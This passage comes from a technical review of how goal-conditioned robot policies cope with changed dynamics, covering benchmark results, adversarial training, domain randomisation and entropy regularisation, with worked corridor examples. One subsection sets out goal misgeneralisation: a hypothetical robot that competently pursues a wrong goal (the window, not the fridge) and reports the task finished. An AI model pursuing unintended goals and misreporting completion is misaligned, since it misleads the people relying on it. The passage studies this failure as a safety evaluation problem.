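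A stricter prediction is that a rewound run should succeed exactly as often as one that had the change from the start. This held to within 3 points, the margin fixed in advance, for only three policies. Most of the others fell short because a rewound run has only the steps that were left when the view changed, typically 28 to 66 fewer than the full 360. When Pakdamansavoji gave both runs the same number of steps, the gap that had been largest shrank from 12.4 points to 1.3. Only UniVLA kept a clear gap, of 4.3 points. This second comparison was exploratory, but it supports the explanation that policies do better after a late change because they have less of the task left to do with a bad view, not because they adapt better.

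Queued actions matter for some policies. X-VLA executes 20 actions before taking a new observation. It beat its rewound runs by 6.2 points, and discarding the queue removed 4.7 of those points. Four other policies have no queue because they replan at every step, and they still beat their rewound runs by 4.0 to 8.1 points.

The closest thing to a dynamics change in CALVIN-MAX is a push on the arm, which lowered success by 5.6 points in the cases where it happened. A block slipping from the gripper lowered success by 4.9 points. Both disturbances are momentary, unlike a failed motor.

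Some of the other changes stay in place for the rest of the chain and continue to lower success. When a policy completed the affected instruction in all three runs, it completed the next one 85.5% of the time without a change, 78.0% with the change in place from the start, and 77.5% with the change arriving mid-motion. Completing one instruction in the changed scene evidently doesn't stop the change from lowering success on the next, unsurprisingly, since the benchmark resets each policy's memory between instructions.

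### Robots that kept working

Some policies lose very little success when the dynamics change. *RL-100* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports training real robot arms on eight tasks, including pouring, folding towels and pushing a T-shaped block into a slot. Each task had its own policy, which took no goal as input, so the results are relevant to goal-conditioned policies only because both kinds of policy use feedback. Each policy first imitated human demonstrations, then improved by reinforcement learning on recordings of its own attempts, and finally practised on the robot. Average success in unchanged conditions was 67.8% after imitation, 91.8% after learning from the recordings and 100% after the final practice.

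Three of their tests changed the physics without retraining:

- **Pushing the block on a more slippery surface:** 100% success.
- **Bowling on a rougher surface:** 100% success. The robot pushes a small curling stone at pins 60 cm away.
- **Pouring water instead of nuts:** 90% success.

People also interfered with the robots by dragging the T-shaped block away, turning a nut against the robot's hand for up to four seconds, and pulling at towels and boxes. Success averaged 96%.

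This result, from real hardware, is the best evidence here that a policy can withstand a moderate change in friction. The results table doesn't give trial counts, but every figure for an individual test is a multiple of ten, which is consistent with ten trials each. With ten trials, even a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate of about 75%.

Training may also have partly prepared the policy for the new friction. The T-shaped block often hung partly over the edge of its slot, where friction varies unpredictably, so the policy had practice with blocks that moved in unexpected ways. It also observes the block continually and pushes it in small steps, which gives it many chances to correct an error. The bowling policy can't correct errors after it releases the stone, so its perfect score probably means that the rougher surface slowed the stone too little to matter.

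It is unclear whether reinforcement learning made these policies robust. Lei and colleagues report results under the changed conditions only for their final policies, not for policies trained only by imitation. The comparison would be worth making because an imitation policy that fails a third of the time on the original surface could lose very little success on a new one.

The second example of resilience does involve goal-conditioned policies. In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) trained a simulated arm without rewards or demonstrations, using the contrastive method described earlier, which learns to match actions with the states that follow them. The arm always practised one difficult goal, such as a peg inside a hole, rather than a mixture of easy and hard goals. Random actions never reached the goal in 600,000 episodes, but the trained arm first put a lid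 on a box after about 3,200 attempts and first inserted the peg after about 15,900.

Liu and colleagues then moved the lid or the peg by up to 5 cm along each axis, either at the start of an episode or partway through. The policies performed well when the object was moved at the start and somewhat less well when it was moved partway through. In three of the four tests, they did better than policies trained on a mixture of goals. The suggested reason is that attempting the hard goal led the arm to explore more widely, so a displaced object was less likely to be in an unfamiliar place. The trained arm also picked up the peg again after dropping it.

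Wide exploration of this kind should help against any change that takes the robot to unusual states, as dynamics shifts often do. The policy wouldn't learn from it that a command has a new effect. The arm's commands worked normally throughout these tests. The scoring was also lenient, because an episode counted as a success if the arm came close enough to the goal at any moment.

### When a test is too hard

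At the other extreme, a 2026 mass-scaling test on AntMaze, a simulated maze for a four-legged robot, left every method near zero. The researchers called the result uninformative. When all methods fail almost completely, their scores don't show which is more robust, even if one of them would have coped with a change half as large. The object-goal robots with a disabled turn action are also close to zero, at 4.6% success.

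A better test would increase the change gradually, as Zhang and colleagues did with the camera shift. At full strength, with the shift present from the start, X-VLA succeeded in 1.3% of cases. At a quarter of that strength, it succeeded in 36.0% when the shift was present from the start and 51.7% when it began mid-task. A similar series for mass or friction would show where each method starts to fail, which is more useful to someone choosing a robot than knowing that they all fail eventually.

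### Lost ability or a wrong goal?

A robot that doesn't reach its goal may have lost the ability to get there, or it may be competently heading somewhere else. In the second case, called *goal misgeneralisation*, a policy keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that the designer didn't intend. This can happen when the intended goal and another one called for the same behaviour throughout training. For example, if the fridge stood next to a window in every training flat, a robot sent to the fridge may have learned to go to the window. Nobody would find out until the robot entered a flat with the fridge in the hall, where it would drive smoothly to the window and report that it had finished the task.

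Success rates don't distinguish a robot that has lost an ability from one that pursues a wrong goal, but the difference matters for safety. A robot that has lost an ability tends to stall or bump into things, and it usually becomes less dangerous as it becomes less capable. A robot with a wrong goal can carry out a long, effective sequence of actions that nobody wanted.

Most dynamics shifts should cause a loss of ability, since the goal and the policy's response to it are the same as before. But the resulting behaviour can look like pursuit of a wrong goal. After the labels are swapped, the corridor robot of the previous section ends up in the pit 99.9% of the time, and an observer might well conclude that it wants to be there. Two checks would correct this impression:

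- **Restore the old dynamics.** The corridor robot immediately succeeds again. The robot that learned to go to the window still goes to the window.
- **Move the goal.** A robot with a reversed motor runs away from its goal, so if the goal moves to its other side, it runs the other way. Its behaviour still depends on the goal. The robot that learned to go to the window ignores the new position of the fridge.

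RobustNav contains the first check, because the same policies attempt the same episodes with and without the fault. The point-goal robots succeed 99% of the time when both turns work, so their failures when one turn doesn't work are almost certainly a loss of ability. The cause is less certain for the object-goal robots, which fail 68% of the time even with working motors. Some of those failures could involve a wrong goal, such as going to the kind of place where televisions usually are, and neither success rates nor counts of early stops would reveal it.

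A dynamics shift could also indirectly reveal that the policy learned the wrong goal. If drift carries the robot into a room it rarely visited in training, the intended goal and the learned one may require different actions there for the first time. Detecting this would require a record of where the robot went and why it stopped.

Pakdamansavoji has a record of this kind for cases where the target block moved mid-task. The gripper turned towards the block's new position within a few steps, in failed runs as well as successful ones, and it passed through the old position in only 27 of the 150 failures. A policy still pursuing the old position would have sent the gripper there, so in most failures the policy responded to the right target but did not complete the motion. This was an exploratory analysis of a moved object, not a dynamics shift, but the same method would work for a dead motor.

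The benchmark also includes a change of goal, in which the robot receives a revised instruction. Success was 9.4 points lower when the revision arrived mid-motion than when it was there from the start, although the sample was small and the difference wasn't significant for any single policy. Here a robot that carries on with the old instruction is pursuing the wrong goal, but it gets the same score as one that switches to the new task and runs out of time. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that in LIBERO-MAX, too, final outcomes don't show whether a policy detected an event or attempted the right response. The same ambiguity arises outside robotics, for example when a language-model agent calls the wrong tool after somebody renames its tools.

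## Does training against disturbances or across many dynamics help?

Training a policy against disturbances, or in many simulated versions of its environment, makes it more robust to moderate changes in physics. In the classic experiment on goal-conditioned policies, a policy trained in one fixed simulation never succeeded on a real robot arm. A policy trained with randomly varied physics succeeded 67% of the time, and one that also had memory succeeded 89% of the time. Swapped actions remain a serious problem for policies without memory. Both kinds of training can also make a robot needlessly cautious.

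### The worst case and the average

Both methods start from a set 𝒫 of possible dynamics, for example every slip rate from 0.1 to 0.3. Let J(π, p) be the expected return of policy π under dynamics p, averaged over goals. Worst-case training looks for

max_π min_{p ∈ 𝒫} J(π, p),

the policy whose lowest return anywhere in the set is as high as possible. The set 𝒫 is then the *robust set*, because the policy's return can't fall below this value for any dynamics in it. *Dynamics randomisation* instead draws p from a distribution ν at the start of each training episode and maximises the average,

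max_π E_{p∼ν} J(π, p).

The two objectives can favour different policies. Suppose the robot from the earlier example must choose at the start between the corridor with the pit and a side passage, through which it reaches the goal 95% of the time whatever the slip rate.

| Route | Success at slip 0.1 | Success at slip 0.3 | Worst case | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 99.9% | 92.7% | 92.7% | 96.3% |
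| Side passage | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

Worst-case training picks the side passage, while randomisation with both slip rates equally likely picks the corridor. If nine floors in ten had the higher slip rate, the corridor's average would fall to 93.4% and randomisation would pick the side passage too. Randomisation therefore depends heavily on ν. *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (2022) adds that when many parameters are unknown, uniform draws almost never land close to the real dynamics. The worst-case objective needs no distribution, but it is very sensitive to where the designer puts the edge of the set.

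### An adversary that pushes the robot

Finding the worst case in a large set takes a lot of computation, so Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained a second network, the adversary, to find damaging disturbances. Their policies made simulated robots walk, swim, hop or balance a pole, and took no goal as input. Extra friction acts like a force against the direction of motion, so a policy that copes with the adversary's pushes should also cope with friction that differs from the simulator's. This reasoning concerns only the dynamics, so it also applies to goal-conditioned policies.

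The robot's policy first learns against a fixed adversary. Then the policy is held fixed while the adversary learns where and when to push, and the two steps repeat. The adversary's reward is the negative of the robot's. It can learn to exploit the robot's motion. For example, when a cart is moving fast under an upright pole, the adversary pushes the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart has to go even faster to stay underneath.

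When Pinto and colleagues changed the robots' mass and friction at test time, adversarially trained policies earned more reward than ordinary ones in most conditions. Stanton, Fakoor and colleagues got more mixed results in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Shifting Dynamics During Deployment*, using an adversary that slightly alters the state after each action. On three of their five simulated robots, the policies tolerated a wider range of masses and friction. On the other two, the strongest disturbance that left ordinary performance intact produced much the same policy as ordinary training.

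Training against adversarial disturbances probably improves robustness more than training against random noise of the same size. *Keep on Going* (2025) compared the two on simulated humanoids, with equal limits on the disturbances, and adversarial training produced more robust policies.

### An adversary that takes over the actions

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, let the adversary interfere with the actions themselves, in two ways. It can replace the policy's action a with its own action ā, with probability α. Or it can always add to the action, so that the robot carries out

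(1 − α)·a + α·ā.

They relate replacement to sudden pushes and addition to a constant force, such as the effect of extra weight. Neither version requires a list of possible masses or friction values, because α alone defines the robust set. For replacement, the set contains all dynamics of the form

p'(s' | s, a) = (1 − α)·p(s' | s, a) + α·p(s' | s, ā),

where ā can depend on the state. In the corridor, the most damaging choice of ā is always "left". A policy that issues "right" then moves towards the goal with probability 0.9 − 0.8α.

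| α | Equivalent slip rate | Success of always issuing "right" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 99.0% |
| 0.25 | 0.3 | 92.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.9 (same as swapped labels) | 0.1% |

Training with α = 0.25 produces a policy that can tolerate a floor three times as slippery as the original, but ordinary training produces the same policy, because "right" is the best label in every cell for any α below 1. Adversarial training changes behaviour only if there is a safer alternative. If the side passage were available and the adversary could not act there, the robot would switch to it once α exceeded about 0.22.

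The robust set includes swapped labels only at α = 1, when the adversary makes every move and the policy has no influence, so there is nothing to learn. The addition version has a similar limit. With α = 0.1, the adversary can reverse any command smaller than a ninth of the maximum, which may push a robot off its goal. It can't make a motor at full strength run backwards.

Tessler and colleagues tuned their method on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, testing each policy on body masses that it hadn't met in training. Replacement worked best there with α between 0.1 and 0.15. Results for addition varied erratically with the settings. On most of the other simulated robots, both versions beat ordinary training, with and without disturbances. Replacement did worse than ordinary training at balancing a pole, perhaps because the adversary was too strong for that task or because the settings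 came from Hopper. (Entropy regularisation, the subject of the next section, aims for similar robustness without an adversary.)

### Adversaries in goal-conditioned learning

None of the robots in those experiments had a goal input. Purves, Liò and Cangea (2022), in *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of an Adversary*, built two environments that do have goals:

- **DigitFlip** models a desk calendar with a row of digits. The agent can increase the digit at its position by one or move to the next position, and it has to produce a target row. The adversary has its own position and the same two actions.
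- **CLEVR-Play** has a point that the agent steers past movable objects to a target location. The adversary moves the point after each of the agent's moves.

EHER and CHER are attempts to improve hindsight relabelling, which normally picks its new goals at random. Half the time, EHER picks the goal for which the critic's score disagrees most with the Bellman equation. CHER picks the goals that are most novel to the learner. On a hard version of DigitFlip, EHER learned faster and more consistently than ordinary relabelling, which seemed to learn nothing in two of six runs, but the best runs of the two methods were similar. CHER was no better than EHER anywhere, and in CLEVR-Play the three methods were indistinguishable.

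The adversarial part, IGOAL, makes good use of goal-conditioning. The agent's policy can pursue any goal, so a copy of it can serve as the adversary by pursuing a state far from the agent's goal. The agent trains first against random moves, then against a copy of itself that the researchers update at regular intervals, so the adversary improves as the agent does.

Purves and colleagues tested IGOAL on an easy version of DigitFlip against six strong adversaries that the agent hadn't met in training. Agents trained with IGOAL did far better than agents trained without it, which made almost no progress. In both environments, IGOAL agents facing random interference outperformed agents trained and tested without an adversary. The growing difficulty seems to be the reason, because a second agent, trained in parallel against the first agent's improving policy instead of its own, learned almost as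 well.

This is good evidence that a goal-conditioned policy can learn to withstand interference, but only indirect evidence that it can learn to handle dynamics shifts. The agent's own commands kept their usual effects, and in DigitFlip the agent could observe the adversary's position. A heavier load or a dead motor, by contrast, is a lasting change that the policy can't observe.

### Pushing a puck under random physics

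Peng and colleagues tested dynamics randomisation on the difference between a simulator and a real robot, which is a lasting, hidden change. Their seven-jointed arm had to move a puck to targets within a 30 cm square, and an attempt succeeded if the puck ended within 7 cm of the target. They did little to calibrate the simulator, and when they gave the real and simulated arms the same target movements, the joints followed visibly different paths.

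They randomised 95 physical parameters, most of them separate values for the individual parts of the arm.

| Parameter | Range in training |
|---|---|
| Mass of each arm segment | 0.25 to 4 times the default |
| Damping of each joint | 0.2 to 20 times the default |
| Strength of the joint controllers | 0.5 to 2 times the default |
| Puck mass | 0.1 to 0.4 kg (real puck: about 0.2 kg) |
| Puck friction | 0.1 to 5 |
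| Puck damping | 0.01 to 0.2 Ns/m |
| Table height | 0.73 to 0.77 m |
| Average extra delay per action | 1 to 8 ms, on top of 40 ms |

They also added random noise to the state readings. Training repeated the following steps:

1. The simulator draws a goal and a new set of parameters, then runs an episode with the current policy.
2. The learner stores the episode together with the parameters that produced it.
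3. When it reuses an episode, it applies hindsight relabelling with probability 0.8. The parameters stay attached, so relabelling never mixes up one kind of physics with another.
4. It updates the critic, which receives the true parameters as an input, and the policy, which doesn't.

Peng and colleagues call this an "omniscient critic". Because its input includes the physics parameters, it can precisely score an action that works on a slippery table and fails on a rough one. The real robot uses only the policy, so nobody needs to know the real parameters.

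The policy instead has a memory, an LSTM (a type of recurrent network), which receives the state and the previous action at each step. Because the goal contains no information about the physics, it bypasses the memory. Training took about 100 million simulated steps, or eight hours on a cluster of 100 processor cores.

Peng and colleagues compared this policy with simpler ones, then retrained it with one source of variation removed at a time. They report the retrained policies' success only on the real robot.

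| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM memory, everything randomised | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| No LSTM, but last 8 states and actions as input | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| No memory | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| No memory and no randomisation | 51% | 0% | 10 |
| LSTM, fixed time between actions | – | 29% | 17 |
| LSTM, no sensor noise | – | 25% | 12 |
| LSTM, fixed arm masses | – | 64% | 22 |
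| LSTM, fixed puck friction | – | 48% | 27 |

Randomisation clearly helps, since the only policy trained without it failed in all ten real trials. It is less certain that memory helps, because the LSTM's 22-point lead over the memoryless policy on the real robot is only about one and a half standard errors.

Timing and sensor noise matter a lot, though people tend to think of mass and friction first. Delay sharply narrows the range of motor strengths that feedback can tolerate, as the earlier example of the robot on a line shows, so a policy trained without varying delays may easily overcorrect.

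Peng and colleagues also stuck a packet of crisps to the bottom of the puck, which made it slide more easily and less evenly. The policy succeeded 91% of the time without retraining. The packet did change the dynamics, although the lower friction was probably within the training range, which spanned a factor of 50. Training also included controllers at half and double strength, but none that ran backwards.

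### Why randomising over swapped actions isn't enough

If engineers swap "left" and "right" in half of the corridor robot's training episodes, a memoryless policy can't tell which episodes are swapped. Any action that moves the robot towards the goal in one kind of episode moves it towards the pit in the other. Always choosing "right" now succeeds 50% of the time on average, which is no better than moving at random.

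A memoryless policy can do somewhat better by acting differently in different cells. It can average at most 77%, for example by issuing "right" in cells 1 and 2, "left" in cell 3 and random labels in cells 4 and 5. With swapped labels, "left" in cell 3 moves the robot towards the goal. With normal labels, "left" in cell 3 moves the robot back, but "right" in cells 1 and 2 keeps it out of the pit until it happens to slip past cell 3. This takes 53 moves on average, compared with 3.7 for the original policy. More training can't improve on 77%, because the policy's input doesn't include whether the labels are swapped.

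A robot with memory can compare its commands with their results. If it acts on the labelling that fits more of its past moves, and gives the command "right" when there is a tie, its average success rate is 94%.

Continuous control has the same problem. The earlier robot on a line needs a gain k between 0 and 2 if its motor works normally (b = 1) and between −2 and 0 if the motor runs backwards (b = −1), so no single gain works for both. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, give a related example in which the state evolves as

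xₜ₊₁ = a·xₜ + uₜ, with a = 1.1 or a = −1.1,

and u is the command. No fixed multiple of the current state keeps x from growing in both cases, but the rule uₜ = −0.21·xₜ₋₁ does, using one step of memory. A reversed motor is harder still. No fixed linear combination of past distances to the goal works for both b = 1 and b = −1, so the policy has to change its rule when it notices that its commands are making things worse.

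Randomisation has theoretical guarantees when the policy has memory. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) compares the return of the best history-dependent policy for randomly drawn dynamics with that of a policy designed for the real environment. Under suitable conditions, the shortfall grows much more slowly than the number of steps H, roughly as √H, or as log³H if the possible environments are finite in number and clearly distinguishable. These conditions include that the real dynamics are in the training set, and that the robot can get from any state to any other in a limited expected time, so that it can recover from mistakes made while working out the dynamics. Without the second condition, the shortfall can grow in proportion to H, which is the worst possible rate. The pit in the corridor violates this condition, and a staircase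 in a real flat would too.

### What robustness costs

In the example with the side passage, the worst-case policy gives up 4.9 points of success on the original floor to gain 2.3 points on the most slippery one. This is worthwhile only if slippery floors are common or failures on them are especially serious. If the robust set includes conditions that never occur, any success given up to handle them is wasted. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (Dong, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a helicopter controller that flies worse in reality because it must also handle physically impossible parameters.

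Experiments often find no such loss, and sometimes find a gain. Without any disturbance, the best adversarially trained policies of Pinto and colleagues earned 7 to 8% more reward than the best ordinary ones on two robots, a running cheetah and a two-legged walker, and were within about 1% on the other three. No policy can beat the best one for the original environment, so ordinary training must have stopped short of it on those two robots. The adversary presumably helped by forcing the robot to explore. The gain may well disappear as ordinary training improves.

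Too much variation does reduce precision in practice. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compared three ranges of randomised physics for a walking humanoid. The typical error in its forward speed was 0.20 m/s with the middle range, 0.27 with the wide one and 0.35 with the narrow one, so too little variation reduced precision more than too much did.

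Several methods try to limit the downside by training for something between the average and the worst case. Dong and colleagues train several adversaries and maximise the average return against the worst k of them. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, sample difficult dynamics more often than easy ones, and they report better results than earlier robust methods, including on dynamics outside the training range. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adjusts the adversary's strength in each state to keep the task solvable. For example, a full-strength disturbance on a narrow bridge would make crossing impossible, and the robot would learn nothing from it.

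### More variation can't replace a good simulator

Randomisation only covers the kinds of variation that the simulator can produce. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) recounts a 2018 project on four-legged robots in which randomised dynamics alone weren't enough. The policies worked on the real robot only after the engineers built a better model of its motors and randomised the remaining uncertainty. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) also recommends improving the model first and then randomising what remains uncertain, for any task that needs precision. The alternative is to keep widening the randomisation ranges as the policy improves, which is how OpenAI trained a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube in 2019.

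The clearest recent evidence on how these factors combine comes from driving. Gu, Chitta and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Distillation for Efficient and Transferable Control Learning*, trained policies to follow a planned path, given as ten upcoming waypoints. The waypoints work like a series of nearby goals, although the policy isn't given a final destination. A detailed driving simulator was too slow for training, so the researchers trained fast neural models to imitate it and trained the policies inside those models. They then tested the policies in the detailed simulator, on a 2.8 km racetrack with seven patches of ice. The table gives the average share of the track the car covered before losing control.

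| Model used for training | Trained on asphalt only | Trained on asphalt and ice |
|---|---|---|
| Physics equations with a learned correction | 40.4% | 83.4% |
| Transformer (a general neural network) | 19.0% | 58.7% |

Training on ice at least doubled the distance with either model. These policies had no memory, but their improvement doesn't contradict the argument about swapped actions, because ice doesn't reverse the steering and the policy can detect a skid from the car's current sideways speed and rate of turning. When Gu and colleagues replaced these readings with a single speed value, the policy trained in the transformer strayed 0.50 m from its path on plain asphalt, up from 0.09 m.

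On asphalt, the transformer predicted the car's motion better than the physics equations did, with an error of 0.21 m after one second instead of 0.33 m. But the policies trained on it steered less smoothly in the detailed simulator. The researchers suggest that a flexible model has subtle errors that a policy can learn to exploit.

Giving the policy a label for the surface (asphalt or ice) didn't help either. With the physics-based model, the distance fell from 83.4% to 28.8%, possibly because the policy relied on the label and the model's imperfect simulation of ice instead of reacting to the skid.

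Gu and colleagues conclude that robustness depends jointly on how accurately the dynamics are modelled, what the policy observes and how varied its training is. The results fit this conclusion, but the experiments mostly changed one factor at a time, and distances varied widely between the ten runs of each policy. How much practice on ice helped also depended on the test. On icy turns inside the training models, it raised success from 27.5% to 39.0% with the transformer but only from 18.0% to 19.5% with the physics-based model, which had the best result on the racetrack.

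## Can a regulariser make a policy robust without an adversary?

A regulariser is an extra term in the training objective that rewards or penalises a property of the policy, such as how random its actions are. Rewarding randomness helps when something blocks the policy's usual route, and on simulated robots with changed masses it worked about as well as training against an adversary. It helps little when actions are swapped. Most other regularisers for goal-conditioned policies target new maps or faulty observations, not changes in what actions do.

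### Rewarding randomness

The *entropy* of a policy's choice in state s measures how unpredictable that choice is:

H(π) = −Σ π(a | s) · log π(a | s),

where the sum runs over actions and the logarithm is natural. A policy that always issues the same label has an entropy of 0, and one that tosses a coin between two labels has an entropy of log 2, or 0.69. *Entropy regularisation* adds this quantity to the reward at every step, so training maximises

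J_ent(π, p, r) = E[ Σ ( r(s, a) + α·H(π) ) ],

where the entropy coefficient α sets how much reward the policy will give up for extra randomness. Ordinary training can settle on one action per state without losing any reward. With the bonus, the policy spreads its choices over actions that lead to similar returns and stays decisive where only one action is good.

The corridor robot has only one good label in each cell, so randomness simply costs it success.

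| Share of "right" commands | Entropy | Success at slip 0.1 | Success at slip 0.3 | Success with labels swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 99.9% | 92.7% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 0.33 | 99.0% | 88.0% | 1.0% |
| 75% | 0.56 | 92.7% | 77.1% | 7.3% |
| 50% | 0.69 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The success rates before and after the swap always add up to 100%, so making the policy more random lowers its success rate in the original corridor by as much as it raises the rate in the swapped one.

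Randomness can make a policy more robust when a task has several good routes. Suppose a robot can reach its goal through two equally good passages and somebody locks one. A policy that always uses the locked passage fails every time, while one that picks a passage at random still succeeds in half its episodes.

### A theorem about entropy and changed dynamics

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, set out to prove that entropy regularisation makes policies robust and to describe the robust set. Their theorem covers episodes of T steps with α = 1 and a positive reward r. To be robust with respect to r, the designer has to train on a different, "pessimistic" reward,

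r̄ = (1/T) · log r(s, a) + H(s' | s, a).

The logarithm makes low rewards count more heavily. The last term is the entropy of the next state. It favours states where the outcome of an action is already uncertain, which should leave an adversary less to exploit. Computing this entropy requires a model of the dynamics, unless the noise is the same everywhere, which makes the entropy constant. The logarithm is undefined for the usual goal-reaching reward of 0 or −1, so the designer would also have to add a constant to make the reward positive.

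The theorem measures how far changed dynamics p' are from the original p by

d(p, p') = Σ log Σ p(s' | s, a) / p'(s' | s, a),

where the outer sum runs over the steps of an episode and the inner one over all actions and next states. The robust set contains every p' for which d is at most ε, averaged over the policy's episodes in the original environment. For this set, the theorem states that

min J_ent(π, p', r) ≥ exp( J_ent(π, p, r̄) + log T ).

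A lemma then shows that ε equals T times the average of H(p') + H(π), where H(p') is the entropy of the next state under the most damaging p'. With finitely many states, H(p') can't be negative, so ε is at least T times the policy's average entropy. Eysenbach and Levine conclude that a larger entropy coefficient gives a larger robust set.

The proof has three steps:

1. The return under p' equals an average over episodes from the original environment, with each episode weighted by how much more or less likely p' makes it. Taking logarithms turns the weights into a loss at each step, so a change in dynamics becomes a change in reward.
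2. A penalty on the size of the change replaces the limit ε.
3. The most damaging change under that penalty leaves the log reward plus the joint entropy of the action and the next state. This is where the entropy bonus comes from.

### What the theorem covers in the corridor

In each cell between the pit and the goal, the inner sum has four terms, one for each combination of a label and a neighbouring cell. If nothing changes, every ratio is 1 and d is log 4, or 1.39 per move. If the labels swap, two ratios are 9 and two are 1/9, so d is log 18.2, or 2.90. By the lemma's formula, ε is at most log 2 + log 2 = 1.39 per move, and a policy that tosses a coin reaches this maximum.

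| New dynamics | d per move | Within the limit of 1.39? |
|---|---|---|
| No slipping | infinite | no |
| Slip 0.05 | 1.77 | no |
| Slip 0.1 (unchanged) | 1.39 | only just |
| Slip 0.3 | 1.17 | yes |
| Slip 0.5 | 1.39 | only just |
| Labels swapped | 2.90 | no |
| One label does nothing | infinite | no |

So even the most random policy's robust set leaves out swapped labels and dead commands. The limit applies to the average over an episode, so an adversary could still swap the labels on about one move in eight if it kept the slip rate near 0.25 on the rest.

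The set also leaves out floors that are less slippery than the training floor, even though they make the task easier. They are left out because d grows when an outcome that occurred in training becomes rare, even if that outcome was a slip. Similarly, in Eysenbach and Levine's example with continuous states, the adversary may shift where the robot ends up only if it also makes the motion noisier.

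The bound itself needs a correction. Consider a single move from cell 3 that earns a reward of 1 whatever happens, and a policy that tosses a coin. The left side of the inequality is 1 + log 2 = 1.69 under any dynamics. The right side is exp(0.33 + 0.69) = 2.77, so the inequality is false. The error is in the second step of the proof. Replacing a limit ε with a penalty should subtract ε from the result, and the published proof omits this. The corrected right side is

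exp( J_ent(π, p, r̄) + log T − ε ),

which is 0.69 in this example.

If ε is fixed in advance, a policy with a higher J_ent still has a higher guaranteed return. But if ε grows with the policy's entropy, as in the lemma, extra entropy enlarges the robust set and lowers the guarantee by the same factor, so the two effects cancel. The guarantee also becomes very weak in long episodes. Over ten moves that each earn a reward of 1, the coin-tossing policy collects 10 under any dynamics, but the corrected bound guarantees only 0.25. The case for entropy regularisation therefore depends mostly on experiments.

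### Obstacles, moved objects and changed masses

Eysenbach and Levine trained simulated robots on one task at a time, with and without a substantial entropy bonus. They appear to have used each task's ordinary reward rather than the pessimistic one, so the experiments test entropy regularisation as engineers normally use it.

In one task, an arm pushed a puck to a target. The ordinary policy always pushed it along the same path, while the entropy-regularised policy used many. When the researchers placed a row of blocks in the way, the ordinary policy almost always hit them and the regularised one often went around.

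They also left the table clear and displaced the puck in a random direction after 20 steps. Policies with different entropy coefficients all did well without a displacement, but only the one with the largest coefficient coped with the larger displacements. This is the clearest sign that a small bonus isn't enough. How large the bonus should be is hard to say in general, because the coefficient α trades entropy against reward and rewards have different scales. The researchers used 0.01 for the test with the blocks and 10 for a task in which an arm presses a button. Many implementations adjust α automatically to reach a target entropy, but the engineer still has to choose the target.

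For a peg-insertion task, an optimisation algorithm searched for the hole position that most hurt performance at each distance from the original. The regularised and unregularised policies both succeeded nearly 100% of the time when the hole moved slightly. At 1.5 and 2 cm only the regularised policy still worked, and at larger distances neither did.

Adding random noise to an ordinary policy doesn't have the same effect as the regulariser. In a navigation task with costly areas near the start, the regularised policy moved predictably past them and became more random afterwards, so it often found a way around a new L-shaped wall. The ordinary policy got around the wall only when given so much noise that it also entered the costly areas.

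Unlike these changes, the test with changed masses alters what the robot's commands do from then on. It repeated Tessler and colleagues' benchmark for action-robust training, and entropy regularisation with a large coefficient was at least competitive with both of their adversaries. The regularised method also used a more recent learning algorithm, which could explain its success. To check this, Eysenbach and Levine gave the adversarial methods larger networks, a second critic or more exploration. These additions made no significant difference, except that a larger network made the adversary that replaces actions the best method for heavy versions of the one-legged Hopper.

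### When a penalty is equivalent to an adversary

For small problems there is an exact link between regularisation and worst-case training, which Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, worked out. They start with an adversary that can change only the rewards. Suppose that in each state it can move the list of rewards, one per action, by a distance of up to δ_r. The most it can take from the policy's expected reward is

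δ_r · ‖π‖,

where ‖π‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared action probabilities. For a policy that always takes the same action, ‖π‖ is 1, and for a coin toss between two actions it is 0.71. The adversary can concentrate its whole reduction on an action that the policy is certain to take, but has to spread it over the actions of a random policy. Training against this adversary gives the same result as subtracting δ_r·‖π‖ from the reward in each state, with no adversary at all.

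If the adversary can also move the transition probabilities by up to δ_p, the penalty becomes

‖π‖ · ( δ_r + γ · δ_p · ‖v‖ ),

where v lists the values of all states. The new term depends on v because the harm from ending up in the wrong state depends on what the states are worth. A penalty on the policy alone, such as an entropy bonus with a fixed coefficient, therefore corresponds to uncertain rewards only. Derman and colleagues call their method "twice regularized" because it penalises both the policy and the values. It takes about as much computation as ordinary training, whereas standard worst-case methods have to solve a separate minimisation at every update.

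The equivalence assumes finitely many states and actions, a known original model, and an adversary that chooses its change separately in each state. Without a restriction like the last one, finding the best robust policy can be NP-hard. The theory is still at an early stage, as *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023), a longer version of the paper, lists only four earlier works that relate robustness to regularisation in reinforcement learning.

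Even the exact penalty can't make a policy robust to swapped labels. In the corridor, a swap changes four transition probabilities per cell by 0.8 each, which gives a distance of 1.6. Changing only the label "right", so that both labels lead towards the pit, gives a distance of 1.13. Any set wide enough to include the swap therefore also includes a corridor where every policy succeeds 0.1% of the time, so worst-case training has no basis for choosing one policy over another.

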